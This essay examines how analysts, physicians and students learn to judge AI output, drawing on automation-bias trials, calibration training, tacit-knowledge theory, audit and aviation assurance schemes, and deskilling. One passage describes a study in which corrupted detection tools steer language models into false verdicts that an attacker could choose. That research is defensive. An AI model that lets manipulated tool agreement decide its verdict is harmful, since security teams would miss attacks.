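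Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested experience more directly in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. All of them learned that the aid could be wrong, but only some encountered wrong diagnoses during training. In a later test, that group checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, though still not all of it. Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis in the test had generally checked less than those who didn't. The experiment was too small to show much about whether the training itself prevented such mistakes.

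The larger experiment by Manzey and colleagues, described earlier, gives better evidence. Students who saw the aid fail near the start checked more thoroughly and were less likely to follow its final wrong diagnosis. But the early failure was also a wrong diagnosis, so these students had already seen that kind of mistake.

In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell tested people on a different kind of failure. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. For one group the automation worked perfectly, for another it misdiagnosed faults, and for a third it failed to detect them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow the automation when it misdiagnosed one. The groups' levels of trust also differed after training, but these differences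 disappeared during the test.

Experience with one kind of AI error may therefore do little to prepare people for another. A security exercise in which an AI repeatedly flags backups as data theft could teach analysts to question its alarms, yet leave them just as willing to trust it when it labels activity harmless. To prepare them for missed attacks, the exercise has to include attacks that the AI labeled harmless.

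Medical schools have begun to combine lectures on AI with exercises in using it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise.

### Scored practice in judging probabilities

To apply the expected-loss rule, people must estimate how likely an output is to be wrong, and they can practise this. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each one. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result.

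The skill transferred only partly, as people improved modestly on several related tasks but not at all on two others. Someone who has learned to judge their confidence about general knowledge may therefore still be poor at judging a language model's answers.

Later research on forecasting tested training on a much wider range of questions. Forecasters in a four-year tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community gave probabilities for world events, and the organisers graded each forecast by its *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

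Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' scores by 6% to 11%. That would lower an average score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. The training taught several habits, including starting from how often similar events had happened before. Its benefit was small but lasted across four years of varied questions, so it was not limited to one narrow task. Practice also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training.

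Neither study asked people to judge AI output, and scoring people's probability estimates doesn't teach them the cost of an error. Exercises with AI output usually save time by including far more errors than users meet at work, which can distort the probabilities people learn.

Suppose a warning sign, such as an empty search, appears in 60% of a tool's wrong "harmless" verdicts and 10% of its right ones. In a class where half the verdicts are wrong, a verdict with the sign has an 86% chance of being wrong. At work, where only 2% are wrong, the chance is 11%. For an adware alert where an error costs $500, a student who still assumes 86% would think the $30 full check from the earlier worked example is worthwhile, when the $2 quick check is better. An instructor can reduce this problem by telling students how often the tool is wrong in practice and having them adjust their estimates.

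### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Twenty hours of training is far more than most of these participants received, but it didn't make doctors immune to bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed this training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

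Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases, but only for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. If the errors lowered reasoning scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 23 points.

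This is strong evidence that trained physicians can still be misled, but it doesn't measure what the training achieved. The trial had no untrained physicians, so we don't know whether they would have lost 10 points or 30. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice in the comparison group rather than damage from bad advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, also recruited physicians who already had AI training.

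*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

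In this trial, part of the judgement about how far to trust each recommendation came from ratings by three language models other than ChatGPT. These models may be good at detecting errors that researchers have planted in ChatGPT's advice, but worse at detecting errors they would have made themselves.

### Do people who say they check also judge better?

Students often report that they check AI output, but fewer think they have become better at judging it. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, surveyed 313 university students in China, mostly about skills they had picked up through use. While 91.6% said they verify AI output and 89.1% said they had become more efficient with AI, 74.4% said they had improved at evaluating the accuracy of its output.

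The 91.6% figure describes what students do now, and the 74.4% figure describes how much they have improved. A student who was always a good judge could report checking without reporting improvement, so the gap doesn't prove that many students check badly. Interviews with 18 of the students give clearer examples of how they check. One asked the AI for links to papers and confirmed that the papers existed. Another treated agreement between different AI answers as a check, although models can make the same mistake. A third consulted authoritative sources for data and citations but admitted, "my judgment is not yet that strong".

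How much checking could achieve depended on knowledge of the subject. One student who was unfamiliar with tax law accepted a wrong answer about it, and concluded that judging such answers depends on understanding the field. A course on AI can teach students to check an answer like that, but they may need to study tax law to recognise the error.

People's ratings of their own AI skills are a poor way to evaluate a course. In the French workshop study, these ratings predicted neither how pupils used the chatbot nor how well they did. The Estonian students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not clearly so about its limitations, which the text also covered.

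### What do security courses offer?

Security teams increasingly want training in AI. In the SANS Institute survey (2026), 73% of practitioners said AI had changed their team's training requirements, up from 51% a year earlier. Bromiley argues there that better-trained teams get more from their tools because their people "know when to trust it and when to step in". That is plausible, but the survey measured demand for training, not its effect on how people check AI output.

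The skills taught also differ from those needed to check a verdict. SANS advertises a course called *Adversarial AI - Penetration Testing AI Systems*. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Such training can teach an analyst how an intruder might fool an AI tool, but deciding which of the tool's 900 "harmless" verdicts to investigate is a different task.

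Instructors already have much of the material for practising that task. The 25 attacks in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* came from training platforms for security analysts and have known answers. An instructor could run an AI tool on such cases, mix its wrong verdicts with correct ones, and give students too little time to check them all, so that they have to choose which to check. The instructor could then count the errors they caught, weighting each by the harm it would have done.

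Ho and colleagues measured the effect of a more common kind of security training, which teaches employees to recognise fraudulent emails. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), they sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,000 employees of a US healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who received training after falling for an email had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than that of untrained employees. This is a good reason to test what people do after a course before assuming that it worked, although spotting a fraudulent email is a different task from checking an AI's verdict, and analysts are more motivated than most office workers.

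## Is the remaining skill tacit, or can it be written down?

Bromiley thinks no lecture can teach how much doubt a particular output deserves. People often call such a skill tacit, but the word can mean different things. If nobody can put the skill into words, a security team has to find people who have it and try to keep them. If nobody has put it into words yet, somebody should interview the experts. If people can describe the skill but learn it only by practising, a written description won't train anyone, though software might still be able to follow it.

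### What "tacit" can mean

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a familiar face out of a thousand without being able to say how. Polanyi considered the objection that witnesses could communicate this knowledge by building a likeness from the police's collections of pictured noses and mouths. He replied that witnesses still can't say how they match the features they remember to the pictures.

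On this view, every written rule leaves the skill of applying it unstated, though that skill may be trivial. An analyst checking whether an address is on the company's VPN list only needs to recognise a match, which hardly takes expertise. An instruction to "escalate anything unusual", however, leaves nearly all the judgement to the analyst.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished kinds of tacit knowledge by why they stay unstated. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could state but don't, because they keep it secret, have no time or don't realise that others need it. In the 1970s Collins studied scientists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser. Nobody succeeded from written sources alone, and those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had built one. The backup schedule that the model lacked is relational knowledge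 that could be written down in one sentence.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge belongs to the body. A physicist can write down how a cyclist keeps their balance, but nobody learns to ride by reading the equations. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group. An example is knowing the customs of cycling in traffic, which differ from city to city. Collins thought people could acquire it only by taking part in the group's life, and that nobody knew how to give it to a machine. An analyst's sense that a request is odd for this particular finance director is partly collective. Collins was writing before language models, which have learned many customs from text, but they can't have learned one office's customs that way if nobody wrote them down.

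### What Bromiley's argument needs

Bromiley's argument about classrooms has roughly three premises:

- **A list of failure modes doesn't tell students how far to doubt the output on the screen.** This is often true, because no list covers every case. But a count sometimes does tell them. If a team has found that 11% of "harmless" verdicts based on an empty search are wrong, an instructor can say so in one sentence.
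- **Hearing a rule doesn't enable people to apply it.** The training experiments partly support this, since some participants applied descriptions of an AI's weaknesses to the wrong questions or ignored correct rules they had written themselves.
- **People learn to apply it through repetition.** This is plausible if they find out when they were wrong.

Together, these premises support only the claim that people have to practise the skill. They would hold even if somebody could write the whole skill down. Bromiley doesn't need Polanyi's stronger claim. Saying that the skill is merely unwritten wouldn't help him either, because then a better textbook might solve the problem.

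The argument also applies only to people. Software could easily use a table of 500 error rates that would be hopeless to teach in a lecture. Bromiley could therefore be right about classrooms even if a program could make many of the same decisions about which outputs to check.

### When does experience produce good judgement?

Practice doesn't always produce skill. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who often judge well in seconds. When they wrote about intuition together in 2009, they expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describes skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern they have learned.

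For intuition to be reliable, the environment has to contain regular cues, and the person needs enough practice and good feedback to learn them. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, so an experienced commander's unease is worth taking seriously. A trader's hunch about a share deserves less trust, because the price already reflects the public information that could have predicted it.

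People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his hunches seemed to be confirmed.

In a SOC, false alarms meet both conditions fairly well. The same backups run every night, and a phone call can often settle whether an odd login was real. Missed attacks are much harder to learn from. Intruders try to look normal and change their methods when defenders start to recognise them. Some cues that a "harmless" verdict is wrong are regular, such as a search that returns nothing, but analysts may wait months for feedback on how much those cues matter, or never get it.

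An analyst may therefore have excellent instincts about false alarms and poor ones about dismissed attacks. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be expert at judging hard data such as the money customers owe, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The analyst can't tell the good instincts from the poor ones by how they feel, because a wrong intuition can be just as convincing as a right one.

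A SOC could repeat the typhoid doctor's mistake. When researchers asked analysts at one company for ideas, someone proposed a tool that would show how the team had handled the same alert before. Suppose an analyst wrongly closes an alert as harmless in June. In July the tool shows that decision to a colleague, who closes the next such alert too. After a year the team may have a dozen "known harmless" cases that nobody has investigated. The tool would be safer if it also showed what evidence the analyst had checked each time.

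Training can limit the harm from mistakes and also supply the missing feedback. In an exercise with known attacks, students can find out within minutes about mistakes they might never discover in the live queue. Bromiley seems to see this problem too, since he told Help Net Security that most teams "aren't instrumented to build that instinct".

### Drawing knowledge out of experts

Kahneman and Klein argue that if an intuition is reliable, somebody can in principle identify the cues behind it, even if the expert can't. In one of their examples, nurses in intensive care for newborns could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers then asked them about particular babies instead of general rules, a method called *cognitive task analysis*. This produced a list of cues, some missing from the medical literature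 and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Later researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to create a course for new nurses.

A SOC could use the same method on AI output. An interviewer might show a senior analyst two similar "harmless" verdicts, one the analyst had accepted and one they had investigated, and ask what made the difference. The team should then test the answers on cases where it knows the truth, because experts can be wrong about their own reasons. *Capturing Tacit Knowledge in Security Operation Centers* (Cho, Happa and Creese, 2020) describes a study in which nurses handling emergency phone calls usually took appropriate action but often explained it inaccurately.

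Another way to capture an expert's judgement is to copy their decisions without relying on their explanations. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein discuss, Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, using the same 11 test scores the clinician had seen. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores, while a person's judgement varies.

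A team could likewise record which AI verdicts its best analyst investigates and fit a formula to those choices. The formula would still work when the analyst was tired. But it could use only what the team had recorded, so it would not include a remark the analyst overheard at lunch about a server migration. It would also reproduce any errors the analyst routinely overlooked.

#### What analysts know but haven't written down

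Anthropologists often learn a group's unwritten knowledge by joining in its work, and some security researchers have borrowed the method. *Using Anthropology to Study Security Incident Response* describes placing researchers in security operations centers to work alongside analysts, because many of the skills were undocumented. Building a tool forces people to state steps they would otherwise leave out. In *An Anthropological Study of Security Operations Centers to Improve Operational Efficiency*, Sundaramurthy (2017) reports capturing some of this undocumented knowledge by building a system to detect phishing emails in near real time.

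The most recent example involves language models. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, placed two doctoral students in a multinational company's security operations center for six months in 2025. The students handled alerts themselves and then built AI tools with the analysts. One tool wrote search queries for the company's security logs. At first it relied almost entirely on examples from the software vendor's website, and many of its queries were poor. Its queries were better when they drew on an example the students had written after investigating failed logins themselves.

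The tool needed more examples from people who did the work. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues' other paper on this fieldwork, reports that the analysts mostly kept these procedures in their heads and that writing examples interrupted them. They were willing to help but kept putting it off until the SOC's director required it. Much of this knowledge was therefore tacit only in Collins's relational sense, and getting it written down took time and the director's order.

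Hahn and colleagues also report that the analysts treated the tools' output as provisional. The analysts considered whether they could quickly compare it with what they knew, whether similar inputs gave consistent results, and whether using it saved more work than checking it created. These criteria are sensible, but none of them concerns the harm a wrong output would do. Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a tool can mistake backups for theft every time. The researchers did not measure whether the analysts' judgements were right.

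Cho and colleagues interviewed ten analysts from six British organisations and asked how they would respond to attacks on a grocer, a power plant and a hospital. The researchers could draw the general procedure as flow charts, in which analysts find out what the attack has affected, look for the cause, contain it, and call in outside help if their team hasn't dealt with anything similar. It was harder to say when an incident was serious enough to escalate to senior management. Participants with less than five years' experience tended to say that every incident in the scenarios was serious enough, and didn't seem to have a consistent threshold.

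More than half of the ten participants said that analysts outgrow written playbooks within months. One called playbooks obsolete because they cover only threats that somebody has already seen. That makes them less useful for new attacks, but analysts still have to handle known ones, and an experienced analyst who ignores the playbook may skip a step. Another participant thought that watching a colleague was useful only for a while, and that "you need to be really doing these yourself". This supports Bromiley's view, but both are practitioners' opinions.

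### Formal schemes for deciding how much to check

Other professions have written rules for how much to check. Auditors, who can't inspect every invoice, use a formula called the *audit risk model*:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

- **Audit risk** is the chance that the auditors approve accounts containing a serious error.
- **Inherent risk** is the chance that such an error arises if the company has no controls to prevent it.
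- **Control risk** is the chance that the company's own controls fail to stop it.
- **Detection risk** is the chance that the auditors' tests miss it.

Auditors decide how much audit risk they can accept, estimate the inherent and control risks, and work out how low the detection risk must be. They can then choose suitable tests. The table applies the formula to an invented audit and to "harmless" verdicts from an AI. For the verdicts, inherent risk is the chance that the AI is wrong, and control risk is the chance that the company's other defences also miss the attack.

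| Case | Acceptable risk | Inherent risk | Control risk | Maximum detection risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a company's inventory | 5% | 80% | 50% | 12.5% |
| "Harmless" verdict on adware | 0.5% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| "Harmless" verdict on a critical server | 0.05% | 2% | 50% | 5% |

A check that catches half of all errors, like the $2 quick check in the earlier worked example, is enough for the adware. The server needs one that catches 95%, like the $30 full check. The AI is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so the checks differ only because the team will accept less risk on the server.

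The model combines auditors' estimates, but auditors still have to make those estimates and decide how large an error must be to count as serious. Unlike the expected-loss rule, the formula doesn't account for whether a test costs more than it saves. Its result is also easy to misread. In the inventory example, 40 of every 100 such accounts would contain a serious error before the audit, and the auditors would miss five of those, which makes the audit risk 5%. But if they approve those five and the 60 sound accounts, about 7.7% of the accounts they approve contain a serious error.

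#### Assurance levels in aviation

DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, bases the amount of checking on what could happen if the software failed. When the possible effects are more serious, developers have to meet more objectives, and someone other than the developer has to verify more of them.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Verified independently |
|---|---|---|---|
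| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The tests also become stricter. At level C they must run every statement in the program. At level B they must also produce each outcome of every decision, and at level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The level doesn't depend on how likely the developers think a bug is. This avoids an estimate that is very hard to make for rare disasters, but wastes some effort on software that was fine anyway. A SOC could do the same by requiring a full check of every "harmless" verdict about the server that holds the administrators' passwords, however well the tool has done so far.

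Someone still has to judge how bad a failure would be, and a mistake in that judgement affects every later step. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS, a system that automatically pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX, as "major". Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond in time. Two crashes involving the system killed 346 people. A security operations centre makes a similar assumption if it gives an AI tool a low rating because an analyst will review its verdicts.

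#### Approval by two people

Many organisations require two people to approve a dangerous or expensive action, such as a large bank transfer. The rule is easy to write down and enforce, and it also prevents one person from stealing the money alone. But it can't specify how carefully the second person checks.

Suppose two people each catch 80% of errors when they check properly. If their misses are independent, together they catch 96%. If the second person approves half of the requests without reading them, that falls to 88%, but the record still shows two signatures. The organisation can ask the second person to reach a verdict before seeing the first one's, which makes copying harder but takes more time. It also has to choose the threshold for requiring a second signature. If the threshold is $10,000, some employees will split larger transfers into smaller ones to avoid it.

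### Rules for AI output

A rule can also determine which AI outputs a person sees. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky built such a rule for fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025; latest version January 2026). They had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each of about 42,000 statements based on Wikipedia was true. They knew the right answers, so they could calibrate these estimates.

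In the first experiment, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They saw the AI's estimate and could search the web. The researchers compared people's accuracy at each level of the estimate with the accuracy of following the AI. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been right half the time. When the AI was confident, people did worse than the AI because they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

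The best policy was therefore to let software decide when the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and to send the rest to people. A second experiment compared this policy with others. The times are averages over all statements, including those that nobody had to read.

| Who decides | Correct | Time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
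| Software only | 73.3% | None |
| Software if the AI is confident, otherwise people without the estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Software if the AI is confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the work was more accurate than having people review everything, and took less than half as long. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain statements made no clear difference. The researchers found that people underused the AI mainly because they trusted their own information too much, not because they distrusted the AI. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements that people rated as definitely false were true.

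The thresholds don't suit a SOC, because this policy gives every error equal weight. If "true" meant "this alert is an attack", the software would close an alert with a 30% chance of being an attack. The researchers note that their method can use other goals, so a team could minimise expected cost instead. With the costs from the earlier escalation example, the software should close only alerts with less than about a 0.5% chance of being an attack.

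It is harder to know whether the AI's 0.5% is right. Agarwal and colleagues had the answer to every statement, but a SOC doesn't know which of its dismissed alerts were attacks. By the rule of three, a team would need to fully investigate 600 alerts without finding an attack to show that the rate in a group of alerts is below 0.5%. At 30 minutes each, that would take 300 hours. Missing feedback therefore limits written rules as well as human intuition, because a team can write down the formula but can't fill in the numbers without finding out which verdicts were wrong.

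#### When the tools themselves are wrong

Under many written procedures, investigators look for agreement between sources. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (October 2026), Zhang tested what happens when that agreement is misleading. Four detection tools classified network traffic as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack. Zhang made some of the tools give the same wrong answer, then asked small language models to reach a verdict or pass the case to a human.

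With one of the four tools corrupted, the models were right in 50% to 88% of cases, and with two, in 16% to 42%. When they weren't right, they usually passed the case to a human instead of giving the false answer. With three corrupted, they gave the false answer about half the time, and 95% of their explanations for it cited the number of tools that agreed. An attacker who controlled three tools could therefore have chosen the verdict. The models also handled disagreement between uncorrupted tools badly. One model passed 63% of these cases to a human, although simple statistical rules got at least 99% of them right.

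To get around the corrupted tools, Zhang compared the traffic itself with known examples, which the tools could not change. Whenever this comparison conflicted with the tools' vote, a fixed rule used it to test the most likely answers. The rule was right every time with up to two corrupted tools, and about 80% of the time with three. Language models that received the same evidence and made the decision themselves did worse than the rule with two corrupted tools, but slightly better with three.

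In an earlier version, the models gave the false answer in 307 cases where the comparison pointed to the right one. In 88% of these, they cited the comparison as support for the wrong answer. They had the evidence they needed in writing and still misread it, as Polanyi might have expected. Applying the fixed rule mechanically to the same number never produced this error.

These models were far smaller than the leading ones, which may weigh evidence better, and the traffic came from a 2017 laboratory dataset. The comparison was always right in the main test, but when Zhang added errors to it, applying the rule sometimes meant overruling four correct tools. An investigator can follow a rule to consult evidence that the suspect tools can't affect, but somebody still has to decide which evidence that is and find out how often it is wrong.

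### Will junior analysts get enough practice?

If people learn to doubt AI output through practice, junior analysts who rely on AI may never become good at it. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves operators the rare, difficult cases, but operators kept up their skills by doing the routine work. An AI that closes the easy alerts would likewise take away the work from which new analysts learn what normal activity looks like.

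Some evidence from other fields supports the worry. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies in Poland before and after doctors began using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so AI may not be the cause. The doctors were experienced and may have lost a skill that juniors would never have gained.

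An experiment by Shen and Tamkin, published in early 2026, is closer to the case of the junior analyst. They had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people need to check an AI's work.

How people use the AI seems to matter, though. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students maths practice with or without GPT-4. On a later exam without AI, students who had used an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had practised alone. Students whose chatbot withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers' help did about as well as those who had practised alone.

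Some analysts believe AI helps them learn. A new recruit told Hahn and colleagues about starting investigations with the AI tool "to get an approach", and thought it could help train other recruits. Another analyst valued the collection of examples behind the query tool because it let team members learn from each other. These are opinions about tools the analysts had helped to design, and nobody tested what the analysts could do without the tools. It is therefore unclear whether the recruit was learning how to begin an investigation or skipping the practice that teaches it.

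The worry is also stronger for some skills. Ordinary SOC work never taught analysts much about the attacks they missed, so juniors who use AI don't lose much practice at catching those, and exercises with known attacks could give them more than their predecessors had. But they risk not learning what is normal in their own company, which analysts learn from hundreds of dull alerts and which no outside course can teach.

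A team could protect that knowledge by having each junior investigate two alerts a day before seeing the AI's verdict. At 30 minutes each, this would take an hour a day and add up to more than 400 cases a year. When the junior and the AI disagree, a senior analyst can review the alert and explain which was right. Some of the alerts should be planted attacks, because the junior and the AI may agree and both be wrong.
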